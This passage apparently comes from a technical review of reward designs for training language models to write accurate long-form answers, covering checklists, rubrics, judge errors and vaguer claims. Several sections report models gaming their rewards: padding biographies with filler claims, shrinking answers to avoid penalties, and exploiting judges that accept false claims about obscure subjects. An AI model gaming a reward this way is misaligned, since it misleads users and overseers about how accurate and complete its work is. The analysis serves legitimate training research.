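One pair of answers shows what the main model learned. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented an asylum riot and a fire, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left these out. It gave the correct founding year, 1736, and called the emergency department one of the city's busiest without inventing a visit count. It also wrote that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, had played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic, which is true of almost any large hospital.

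The evidence for the relevance term is limited. Chen and colleagues trained the model to win comparisons with its original version, then tested it on the same kind of comparison, though with a different judge. No people checked the results. Amatya and colleagues failed to reproduce the gains in a run with a tenth of the training. A preference for one whole answer over another also doesn't show what the losing answer left out.

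### Checklists of facts the model knows

Li and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, replace the general bonus with a list of facts for each question. They take the facts from the model itself, before training begins:

1. The model writes eight different answers to the question.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight.
3. A verifier compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
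4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become the checklist.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this process found about 38 true claims per question and reduced them to a checklist of about 11. During training, another model marks each item as correctly stated, contradicted or missing. Suppose the checklist for Maria Claes has ten items, and a biography states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, and its precision on the checklist is 6/7 because precision ignores omitted items. Repeating a fact or adding general remarks about Belgian botany cannot raise either number.

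A model could still cover the list but make up other claims. Li and colleagues therefore add a truthfulness reward from a small model they trained on the supported and refuted claims. This model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, without searching for evidence, and the reward is the average of these estimates. The total reward also includes small terms for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length.

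Li and colleagues tested the combination on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B model. The table shows results on LongWiki, a test built from Wikipedia articles, except for the last column, which comes from LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects. Recall is measured against a quota of 32 true claims.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1@32 | LongFact wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
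| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

The truthfulness reward alone made answers more accurate but much less detailed. Adding the checklist raised recall slightly above the original model's and kept precision clearly higher. The loss of detail occurred only on LongWiki. On LongFact, the model trained only on truthfulness had slightly higher recall than the original (0.633 against 0.614), although it still lost most comparisons. Win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look because the original was a raw text-continuation model guided by only ten example answers.

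In another experiment, Li and colleagues started from a version of the model that already followed instructions and compared their checklist reward with a simpler one, which combined a FActScore with a bonus for the number of claims. The simpler reward nearly matched the checklist on F1. It scored lower on LongWiki (0.610 against 0.651) and LongFact (0.685 against 0.692), but slightly higher on Factory, a harder set (0.247 against 0.242). F1 here counts true claims against a quota, so it cannot show whether the checklist made answers more relevant. It may have, since the checklist had higher win rates on both LongFact (79.3% against 70.3%) and Factory (66.5% against 61.5%).

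The checklist method is also faster during training. Scoring an answer takes about two seconds when the steps run in parallel, compared with nearly eleven seconds for FActScore or VeriScore, because all the searching happens beforehand. Li and colleagues say this preparation takes about 20 hours.

Because the checklist takes its facts from the model's own drafts, training doesn't reward facts the model could only guess. But a full score is also weak evidence that a biography includes what readers need. If the only supported facts in the drafts are that Claes was a botanist and came from Ghent, the checklist has two items, and a one-sentence biography covers both. The method also drops any true fact that Wikipedia does not support, and it misses any fact the model has learned but did not include in its eight drafts. Li and colleagues accept this restriction because they want to train the model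 to express facts it has already learned rather than teach it new ones.

A checklist can instead come from the documents the model uses to answer. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the model retrieves web pages about the question. A second model extracts short facts from each page and merges them into one list, and the reward is the share of the list that the answer covers. Beyond a set length, the reward shrinks as the answer gets longer. The system, RioRAG, recalled 72.8% of the facts in a LongFact test. Recall fell to 56.2% without the length rule, and to 37.0% when the system built the list from whole pages without extracting facts first.

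Surprisingly, removing the length limit lowered recall. Without the limit, answers grew longer during training while the reward hardly changed, so the extra text evidently covered few new items. The RioRAG reward has no separate term for false claims. This may be tolerable when the answer summarises retrieved pages, but it would be riskier for a model writing about Claes from memory.

### A rubric for each question

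A rubric is a checklist of the points a good answer to one question should cover, whether or not the model knows them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, trains models on HealthBench, a set of health questions that each have their own criteria. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the normalised sum of their weights. Some weights are negative, so a rubric can also penalise particular faults, such as recommending an unsafe dose.

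In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rubrics. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each drafted one, and a third model merged the drafts into a list of at most 25 required and optional points. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. Optional points can add at most 0.2, and only if the answer includes every required point.

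Suppose the rubric for Claes has five required points, including her training, her teaching post and her main discovery, and four optional ones. An answer with four of the required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64. An answer with all five required points and one optional point scores 0.85. A model therefore cannot make up for omitting Claes's main discovery by listing minor details.

Wang and colleagues combined coverage with a strict measure of accuracy. An answer is grounded, with a value of 1, if the judge finds no factual sentence that is contradicted or lacks support, and otherwise its value is 0. The judge uses a supplied document if there is one and general knowledge if not. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with five rewards:

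- Grounding only.
- Grounding with general bonuses, which adds 0.1 × ln(1 + supported sentences) and 0.1 for winning a comparison with the original model. This adapts the reward of Chen and colleagues, but replaces the share of true claims with the all-or-nothing measure.
- Grounding and rubric, each with a weight of 0.5.
- Grounding, rubric and relevance, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, where relevance again means winning a comparison.
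- Rubric only.

Half of the 4,000 training questions came with documents. The next table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, then scores on two tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench tests whether a model can use new material in its prompt and scores the answers with checklists. The creative-writing score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's writing to a fixed competitor's.

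| Reward | Grounded answers | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Grounding and general bonuses | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
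| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |

With the grounding-only reward, the share of fully grounded answers nearly doubled and coverage fell by about a quarter. With the rubric-only reward, answers covered more of the rubric and contained more than twice as many claims as the original model's, but the share with no unsupported sentences fell to less than one in ten. The three-part mixture improved on the original model in every column, though it improved grounding much less than the grounding-only reward did.

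Coverage differed greatly between the test sets, which the average doesn't show. On the set that asks for biographies from memory, coverage fell from the original model's 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including rubric only. Because the drop was so uniform, it probably has a cause other than the choice of reward. On the other three sets, average coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 with the grounding-only reward, and rose to 0.55 with the general bonuses and 0.65 with the three-part mixture. Rubrics still have an advantage on these sets, but grounding alone looks less harmful, and the general bonuses look better than Wang and colleagues suggest.

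The memory test also shows a risk of using rubrics. The rubric-only model wrote about 29 claims per biography, covered less than 5% of the required material, and produced no fully grounded answers. A rubric may require Claes's main discovery even if the model has never seen it mentioned, and a reward without an accuracy term doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The checklists of Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they contain only facts that the model has already produced.

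### The second model and the unfamiliar tasks

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Before training with these rewards, 20.6% of its answers were fully grounded and its coverage was 0.364. The grounding-only reward and the one with general bonuses both raised the share of fully grounded answers to about 50% and cut coverage to about 0.2. It is unclear which exact figures belong to which of these two rewards, because the paper's main table and its detailed results list them the opposite way round. The rubric-only reward lowered the share of fully grounded answers to 14.9% and raised coverage to 0.528.

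The three-part mixture scored 0.382 for grounding and 0.461 for coverage. The sum of grounding and rubric had nearly the same coverage, 0.457, and much better grounding, 0.499. The relevance term therefore did not help this model on factual questions.

In early runs with grounding alone, the DeepSeek-trained model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The penalty stops the most extreme shortening, but a model can still omit most of what the question calls for without incurring it.

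On the two unfamiliar tasks, the ranking of the rewards nearly reversed. Qwen's creative-writing win rate fell from 0.208 to 0.108 with grounding alone and rose to 0.376 with the rubric alone. The DeepSeek-trained model started with low scores of 0.064 on CL-bench and 0.046 on creative writing. The two rewards without a rubric reduced these scores to around 0.02, while the three-part mixture raised them to 0.095 and 0.058, slightly above the rubric-only reward.

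Stories contain few factual claims, so learning to avoid unsupported statements does little to improve them, and learning to write less can make them worse. This may explain why grounding alone gave poor results. The success of the rubric-only reward is harder to interpret because CL-bench scores answers with checklists, much like the training reward, and the judge of creative writing may have preferred longer texts. The results are stronger evidence that accuracy training can damage other skills than that rubrics improve writing in general.

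### Whether an error should cancel the credit for coverage

A designer can add grounding and coverage, as Wang and colleagues did in their mixtures, or gate them, which means multiplying them so that one unsupported sentence reduces the reward to zero. The next table applies both methods to the replies about Claes. It assumes that A covers one of the five required points, B covers four, and C covers all five and one optional point, and that B and C win the relevance comparison. The abstention is long enough to avoid the penalty for short answers.

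| Reply | False claims | Coverage | Coverage × grounding | Three-part sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| B | 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With gating, B and C score the same as an abstention, however much they cover. On a hard question, every draft may contain an error, which would make all the rewards zero and leave GRPO with no training signal. The sum still ranks such drafts by coverage. Wang and colleagues write that gated rubric rewards perform as poorly on unfamiliar tasks as grounding alone, but their main results include no gated version.

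The first false sentence lowers the sum by 0.5, which is more than full coverage can add, so A and the abstention both score higher than the fuller biographies. Further false sentences don't lower the sum, because the answer has already lost its grounding credit. C therefore scores higher than B despite having eight false claims to B's three. A measure that counts errors, such as the share of true claims, would avoid this.

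*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the opposite advice for models that build software tools, where a program checks whether the output works and a language model rates its quality. The paper recommends ignoring the quality rating whenever the program's check fails. If the two scores are added instead, a broken tool can still score 0.2 when the language model rates it highly, and training may reinforce it if the other attempts are worse.

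The two recommendations concern different kinds of failure. A tool that doesn't run is useless however well the judge rates it, but a biography with one wrong date can still tell the reader most of what they wanted to know. Gating makes sense for errors that ruin the whole answer, such as describing the wrong Maria Claes. Gating on a single wrong date discards the credit for everything the biography gets right.

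## When imperfect judges compute the score

All of these rewards need labels for which claims are true, and during training a program has to supply them. It typically extracts the claims from an answer, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Every step produces mistakes. Some mistakes only add noise, but a model in training can learn to exploit any that recur.

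### Errors in extraction, search and judgement

Automatic checkers split the same answer into different claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, ran five checkers on long answers that people had already split into claims and labelled. The overlap between a checker's claims and the reference claims, measured as F1, ranged from 31% for FActScore to 57% for SAFE. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low overlap to checkers that split answers into too many small or redundant claims. They matched claims by wording, though, so a correct claim in different words could count as a miss. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore also counted bare song titles as claims about her, and in another biography it counted "a community leader" and "an community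 leader" as two separate facts.

The search step can miss existing evidence, and a true claim without evidence then gets the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models judged claims 14 to 22 percentage points more accurately with evidence chosen by annotators than with documents from a simple keyword search. On a set of claims about climate, the verdicts were worse with the keyword search documents than with no evidence.

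A fact-checker can also reach the wrong verdict when it has good evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one small open model check 293 claims, first against small collections that contained little besides the relevant evidence, and then against full collections of Wikipedia passages and web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. But even with the small ones, the checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but the checker's consistency rules overturned those verdicts.

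One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the model had marked no passage as supporting the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

### How false approvals lower the threshold

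Errors in the labels change which claims are worth making. Under the net claim score, a claim earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and loses λ points if the judge rejects it. Suppose the judge accepts every true claim but also a share *a* of the false ones. A claim with probability p of being true then has a probability of p + a(1 − p) of being accepted, and making it raises the expected score when

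p + a(1 − p) > λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, with a judge that accepts 30% of false claims, this becomes p + 0.3(1 − p) > 0.5, or p > 0.29. The penalty should discourage any claim less than 50% likely to be true, but the model now gains by stating some claims that are more than twice as likely to be false as true. The table shows the threshold for other judges and penalties.

| False claims the judge accepts | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
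|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 44% | 78% | 89% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% | 86% |
| 50% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

Real checkers may accept more than 30% of false claims. On the answers with human labels, Zheng and colleagues found that VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore, accepted 36% of unsupported claims, FActScore 47%, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. With a judge that accepts 66% of false claims, a model trained at λ = 1 would gain about 0.3 points on average from a false statement.

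A judge that rejects true claims has the opposite effect. If it rejects 20% of them and accepts no false ones, the threshold at λ = 1 rises to 62.5%. At λ = 4, even a claim that is certainly true has an average score of zero, because the penalties from the 20% of rejections cancel the rewards from the acceptances.

Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore's errors were mostly wrong rejections. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. This is hard to reconcile with the 50% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same checker. The two tests used different answers and reference labels, and Amatya's labellers judged claims only from retrieved evidence, so evidence that misled the checker could have misled them too. A designer probably has to measure both error rates on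 the kind of answers the model will write.

If the judge's error rates are known, the penalty λ can be adjusted to correct for them. With a judge that accepts 30% of false claims, raising λ from 1 to about 1.86 restores the 50% threshold. But this assumes the judge is equally likely to accept any false claim. If it accepts most false claims about obscure botanists and few about presidents, the model can still raise its score by inventing facts about the botanist Maria Claes.

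### Reward models that guess

Claim checking is slow, so some trainers check a limited number of answers and train a reward model to predict the results for the rest. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024) found that when such a model lacks the knowledge to judge an answer, its prediction is a guess that depends on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. In a test with short questions, they trained one reward model on data where all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct. It predicted high rewards for answers to other unfamiliar questions, whether right or wrong. A second reward model, trained on data where all those answers were wrong, predicted low rewards for answers to other unfamiliar questions.

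Kang and colleagues argue that rewards that are too high do more damage than rewards that are too low. Suppose one biography of Claes includes an invented birth year and another leaves the year out. If the reward model marks the invented year as correct, the first biography scores higher, so training encourages more inventions. Marking a correct year as wrong only trains the language model to leave it out.

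The experiments compared a standard reward model with a conservative one on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. Llama 2 7B wrote the answers and was also the base for both reward models. The labels came from FActScore, with 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 60%. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which included correct facts that Llama could not recognise as correct. The conservative model was trained on Llama's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to associate those subjects with low rewards.

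| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference texts only | 47% | 45% |
| With the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Both reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one helped by reducing the number of false ones. Part of its advantage may come from its training data rather than its conservatism. It was trained on text from the same underlying model whose answers it later scored, while the standard reward model was trained on another model's text.

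Reward models for general preferences have a different weakness with long texts. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reward model scored a true answer above a copy that was identical except for inserted false statements. The answers ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o did worse as answers grew longer, even though the longer ones contained more errors, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those at the beginning or end. A smaller model built only to output scores handled longer answers better, but was best at spotting errors near the end.

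Huang and colleagues tested only these two models in this way. If other models behave similarly, a false claim in the middle of a long biography will often lower the score less than the same claim in the last paragraph.

GPT-4o also gave many answers identical scores. In the main part of the benchmark, where it usually had to find the best of four answers, it succeeded 60.9% of the time when it saw them together and 41.1% when it scored each one separately. Huang and colleagues count a tie as a failure, which is harsh for an evaluation but reasonable for GRPO training, where ties provide no signal.

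### When every claim has to pass

A judge's errors matter more when a single rejected claim removes most of the reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that ran the rubric experiments) gave an answer 1 point only if the judge found every claim supported. To discourage very short answers, it subtracted 0.2 points from a bare answer, 0.1 from one with some additional information, and nothing from a comprehensive one. It also subtracted 0.2 for garbled text.

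This penalty is small compared with the risk of a longer answer. A bare answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8 points. A comprehensive answer earns more only if the chance that all its claims pass is above 80%. With 23 independent claims that each have a 99% chance of passing, that chance is 79%, so the bare answer is the better choice.

The trained models did write less. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on three tests: answering from a supplied document, writing biographies, and answering general factual questions from LongFact. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by their accuracy.

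| Test | Claims per answer | Accuracy of claims | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On biographies, where the original model was usually wrong, the shorter answers contained more true claims than before. On the other two tests, accuracy was already high, and the model lost many true claims while removing only a few false ones. A second model, MiMo-7B, lost true claims on all three tests.

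Wang and colleagues described the brevity as reward hacking and tried two other ways to prevent it. One rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original's long answers contained so many errors that the judge still rated the shorter ones higher. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the number in the original model's answer. This produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

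Early experiments with Gemini Flash as the judge gave worse results than those with GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter, but the judges were not compared systematically. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the test with supplied documents, so some of the improvement on that test may reflect what that judge accepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, graded the other two tests.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

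Most papers that claim progress in this area use their own models, questions and judges. Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods and compared them under the same conditions. FLAME uses DPO on pairs of answers ranked mainly by precision, and FactAlign reinforces answers with a high F1@100. KnowRL and FAITH reward correct short answers and appropriate abstention. The fifth method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, comes from Chen and colleagues.

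They first repeated each method in its original setting, as far as the available code and data allowed, and none of the published results held up in full:

- FLAME's answers were more accurate than those from standard training, as its creators had reported, but a judge preferred them only 38% of the time instead of the published 51%.
- FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on F1@100. A model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without part of the original data, scored 2.6 points below its own starting model.
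- KnowRL's released model became more accurate on the questions it attempted, but it declined 93% of them, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.
- FactGRPO raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original paper, and the number of supported claims fell.
- FAITH, without its final stage, raised precision by 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 in the published version of the same test.

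For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on biographies, general fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions. The next table shows the biography results, with VeriScore checking the claims. For the last two columns, a language model first removed claims that do not answer the request.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
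|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall, and only two individual results were, both in this table. FAITH had significantly higher precision after the relevance filter, but only because its answers to biography requests were about three words long. FactGRPO's F1 after filtering was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, but this gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the quota from 20 claims to 23. On short questions, no method improved significantly, and FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy on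 TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### What the rewards encouraged

The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same version described the life of the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. This version was trained without the relevance term, but adding the term changed little. It contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

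Among the models that wrote full answers, filler claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies. FactGRPO's rate was 36%, so its filler is not strong evidence against its reward. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of these models by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. FactGRPO lost less than the untrained model on biographies (4.1 points against 6.8) but more on general instructions (15.3 against 12.7). In the manual audit, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Because it removes too many claims, Amatya and colleagues treat the drops in precision as upper limits.

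The other rewards had different faults. KnowRL's reward includes a factual check that looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which doesn't work for open questions. It also includes a check for formatting tags, which the model never wrote when answering such questions. This left little to guide long answers, which became longer and less precise. FAITH first learns to imitate short reference answers, and its reward model then accepts any answer that the reference contains, even an incomplete one. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during the imitation stage and stayed there. In the separate FactAlign run, the number of claims per hundred words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

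Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each of the five rewards. Only the FactAlign and FactGRPO rewards scored their own method's answers highest, and FactGRPO's did so only because every other model's answers failed its format check. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of what the methods could achieve with full training. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and adjusted only a small set of added weights (an adapter) instead of the whole model. Its reward hardly rose during training. Amatya and colleagues accept that the run does not refute the method. They trained each method once, on a single 8-billion-parameter model, and trained FLAME partly on answers from a larger model instead of the model's own. However, the incentive to write filler claims follows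 from the formula, so it does not depend on how long training lasts, and Chen and colleagues had already seen a model exploit it.

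## Options between a full answer and none

A model that is unsure when Maria Claes was born can still write her biography without presenting a guess as fact. It can leave the date out, give only the year or the century, or give the date and say that it is uncertain. The net claim score handles only the first option properly, by neither adding nor subtracting points for a missing date. It gives a vague claim as many points as a precise one, which is why the ReSearch models' biographies lost detail, and it has no rule for claims hedged with words like "probably".

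### What a vaguer claim is worth

Suppose the model is 40% sure of the exact day Claes was born, 70% sure of the year and 98% sure of the century. A designer can give each version an information value, v, and pay that amount instead of a full point if the claim is true. With a probability p of being true, the claim's expected score is

p × v − λ(1 − p)

The table uses information values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and compares the result with a score that gives every true claim one point.

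| Claim | Probability | Information value | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.25 | Equal credit, λ = 1 | Equal credit, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40% | 1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Year | 70% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Century | 98% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With equal credit, the century scores highest at both λ = 0.25 and λ = 1. With information values, the year is best for penalties below 0.8, which include λ = 0.25, and the century is best from 0.8 to 9.8, which includes λ = 1. Above 9.8, the model should leave the date out. The exact day is never the best choice, because the year earns slightly more on average and is wrong half as often.

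A claim is worth making when p is above λ/(λ + v). At λ = 1, this threshold is 50% for the day, 63% for the year and 83% for the century. A vaguer claim must be more likely to be true because it has a lower value v if true but the same penalty λ if false.

It isn't obvious that the penalties should be equal. If the designer also multiplies the penalty by the information value, the year scores highest at λ = 1, with 0.24 points to the century's 0.19. The formula also ignores near misses. The model has a 30% chance of getting the day wrong but the year right, and the score then treats the date as false.

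### Older theories of informative guesses

The philosopher Isaac Levi worked on this trade-off in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes truth and information as the two basic values in his theory of inquiry, and Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces Levi's later philosophy back to the book. Levi was concerned with what an inquirer should come to believe. For each candidate belief, he takes the probability that it is true and subtracts a penalty for the possibilities it leaves open:

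expected epistemic utility = probability − b × share of possibilities left open

The factor b measures the inquirer's boldness. At b = 0, only truth matters, so the inquirer never adds a belief that could be wrong. Levi limits b to 1 because a bolder inquirer would rather accept a contradiction than suspend judgement, since a contradiction rules out every possibility even though it cannot be true.

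If the share left open is 1 minus the information value, at b = 0.5 the century of Claes's birth scores 0.58, the year 0.50 and the day 0.40. At b = 0.9, the order reverses and the day scores highest, although it is 60% likely to be wrong. This happens because Levi's formula gives credit for informativeness whether or not the belief is true. The formula in the table gives that credit only to true claims, which seems safer for a model whose readers cannot tell which of its precise statements are made up.

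Readers seem to give some credit for precision even when an estimate misses the truth. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had people rank estimates of unknown quantities, and the rankings supported a model that scores estimates by adding accuracy and informativeness. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) gives an example. Respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Only the second range contains it, but 90% judged the first to be better.

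Yaniv and Foster measure error by dividing the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range. An estimate of 120–140 misses by 29 and has a width of 20, so its error is about 1.5. An estimate of 130–132 misses by about the same distance, but its error is 14 because the range is much narrower. Unlike a count of true and false claims, this measure gives partial credit for near misses. In the United Nations example, the wide range is still more accurate, with an error of about 0.06 against 1.4 for the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster therefore conclude that respondents preferred the narrow range because it was more informative.

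People who produce estimates also favour precision. In one of the 1997 experiments, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. Only 43% of the ranges contained the answer. For the median participant, the ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to indicate roughly how large an error to expect, not to set firm limits.

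In memory research, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) similarly showed that people adjust how coarse their answers are to balance accuracy against informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they were free to be vaguer. Their explanation is that people want an answer to be both informative enough and likely enough to be correct, and someone who knows little cannot give an answer that is both. Saying "I don't know" avoids the conflict. By this reasoning, the century of Claes's birth may be too vague to be worth stating.

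These findings suggest that where a reward comes from affects which way it is biased. A score that counts supported claims favours vagueness. If people comparing chatbot answers behave like the respondents in the United Nations example, a reward model trained on their preferences will favour precision even where precision produces errors. The experiments used single numbers, though, and people may judge long texts differently.

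### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had photographed such planets nearly two decades earlier, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion after the mistake drew attention. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that Bard could have avoided the error by claiming only that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets.

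Selective abstraction is a method for making the uncertain claims in a finished answer less specific. The model splits its answer into atomic claims and assigns each a confidence score. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too. The program selects the most specific version above the threshold, and the model combines the resulting claims into a new text.

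This rule needs only an order from specific to vague, with no information values. It can therefore choose a claim that passes the threshold but has a lower expected score than a vaguer one. At λ = 1, the usual threshold is 50%, and the most specific claim about Claes's birth above 50% is the year, whereas the expected score favours the century. At λ = 0.25, the threshold is 20% and the rule picks the exact day, whereas the expected score favours the year.

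Goren and colleagues do need information values to evaluate the results, and they calculate them from the number of people or things a claim could describe. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in a claim is

1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

This gives about 0.39 for "born in London" and 0.28 for "born in England". A claim that fits everyone, such as "Alan Turing is a person", scores 0, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1.

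The measure has a weakness as a training reward because it scores how much a claim narrows down the possibilities rather than how much it helps answer the question. If Claes was the only person in the database with a parrot called Otto, that fact would earn a full point, while her birthplace and profession would earn less. Querying a database about every claim would also slow down training. Goren and colleagues use the measure only for evaluation and warn that it is not a universal definition of information.

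They tested the method with five models on the 183 FActScore biographies and on 76 LongFact questions. For each confidence threshold, they measured the share of unsupported claims and how much of the original answer's information remained. They compared the area under the resulting curve with the area for a method that only deletes doubtful claims. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

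| Model | Biographies: deletion | Biographies: vaguer claims | LongFact: deletion | LongFact: vaguer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 13.99 | 12.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 36.42 | 28.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 32.38 | 27.86 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 | 40.31 | 15.79 | 14.02 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 | 41.09 | 30.27 | 27.26 |

Making claims vaguer gave better results than deleting them in all ten comparisons, with an average improvement of about 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. Changing a doubtful birthplace from "London" to "England" keeps most of the information that deleting it would lose, so the program can keep the same total information with fewer risky claims.

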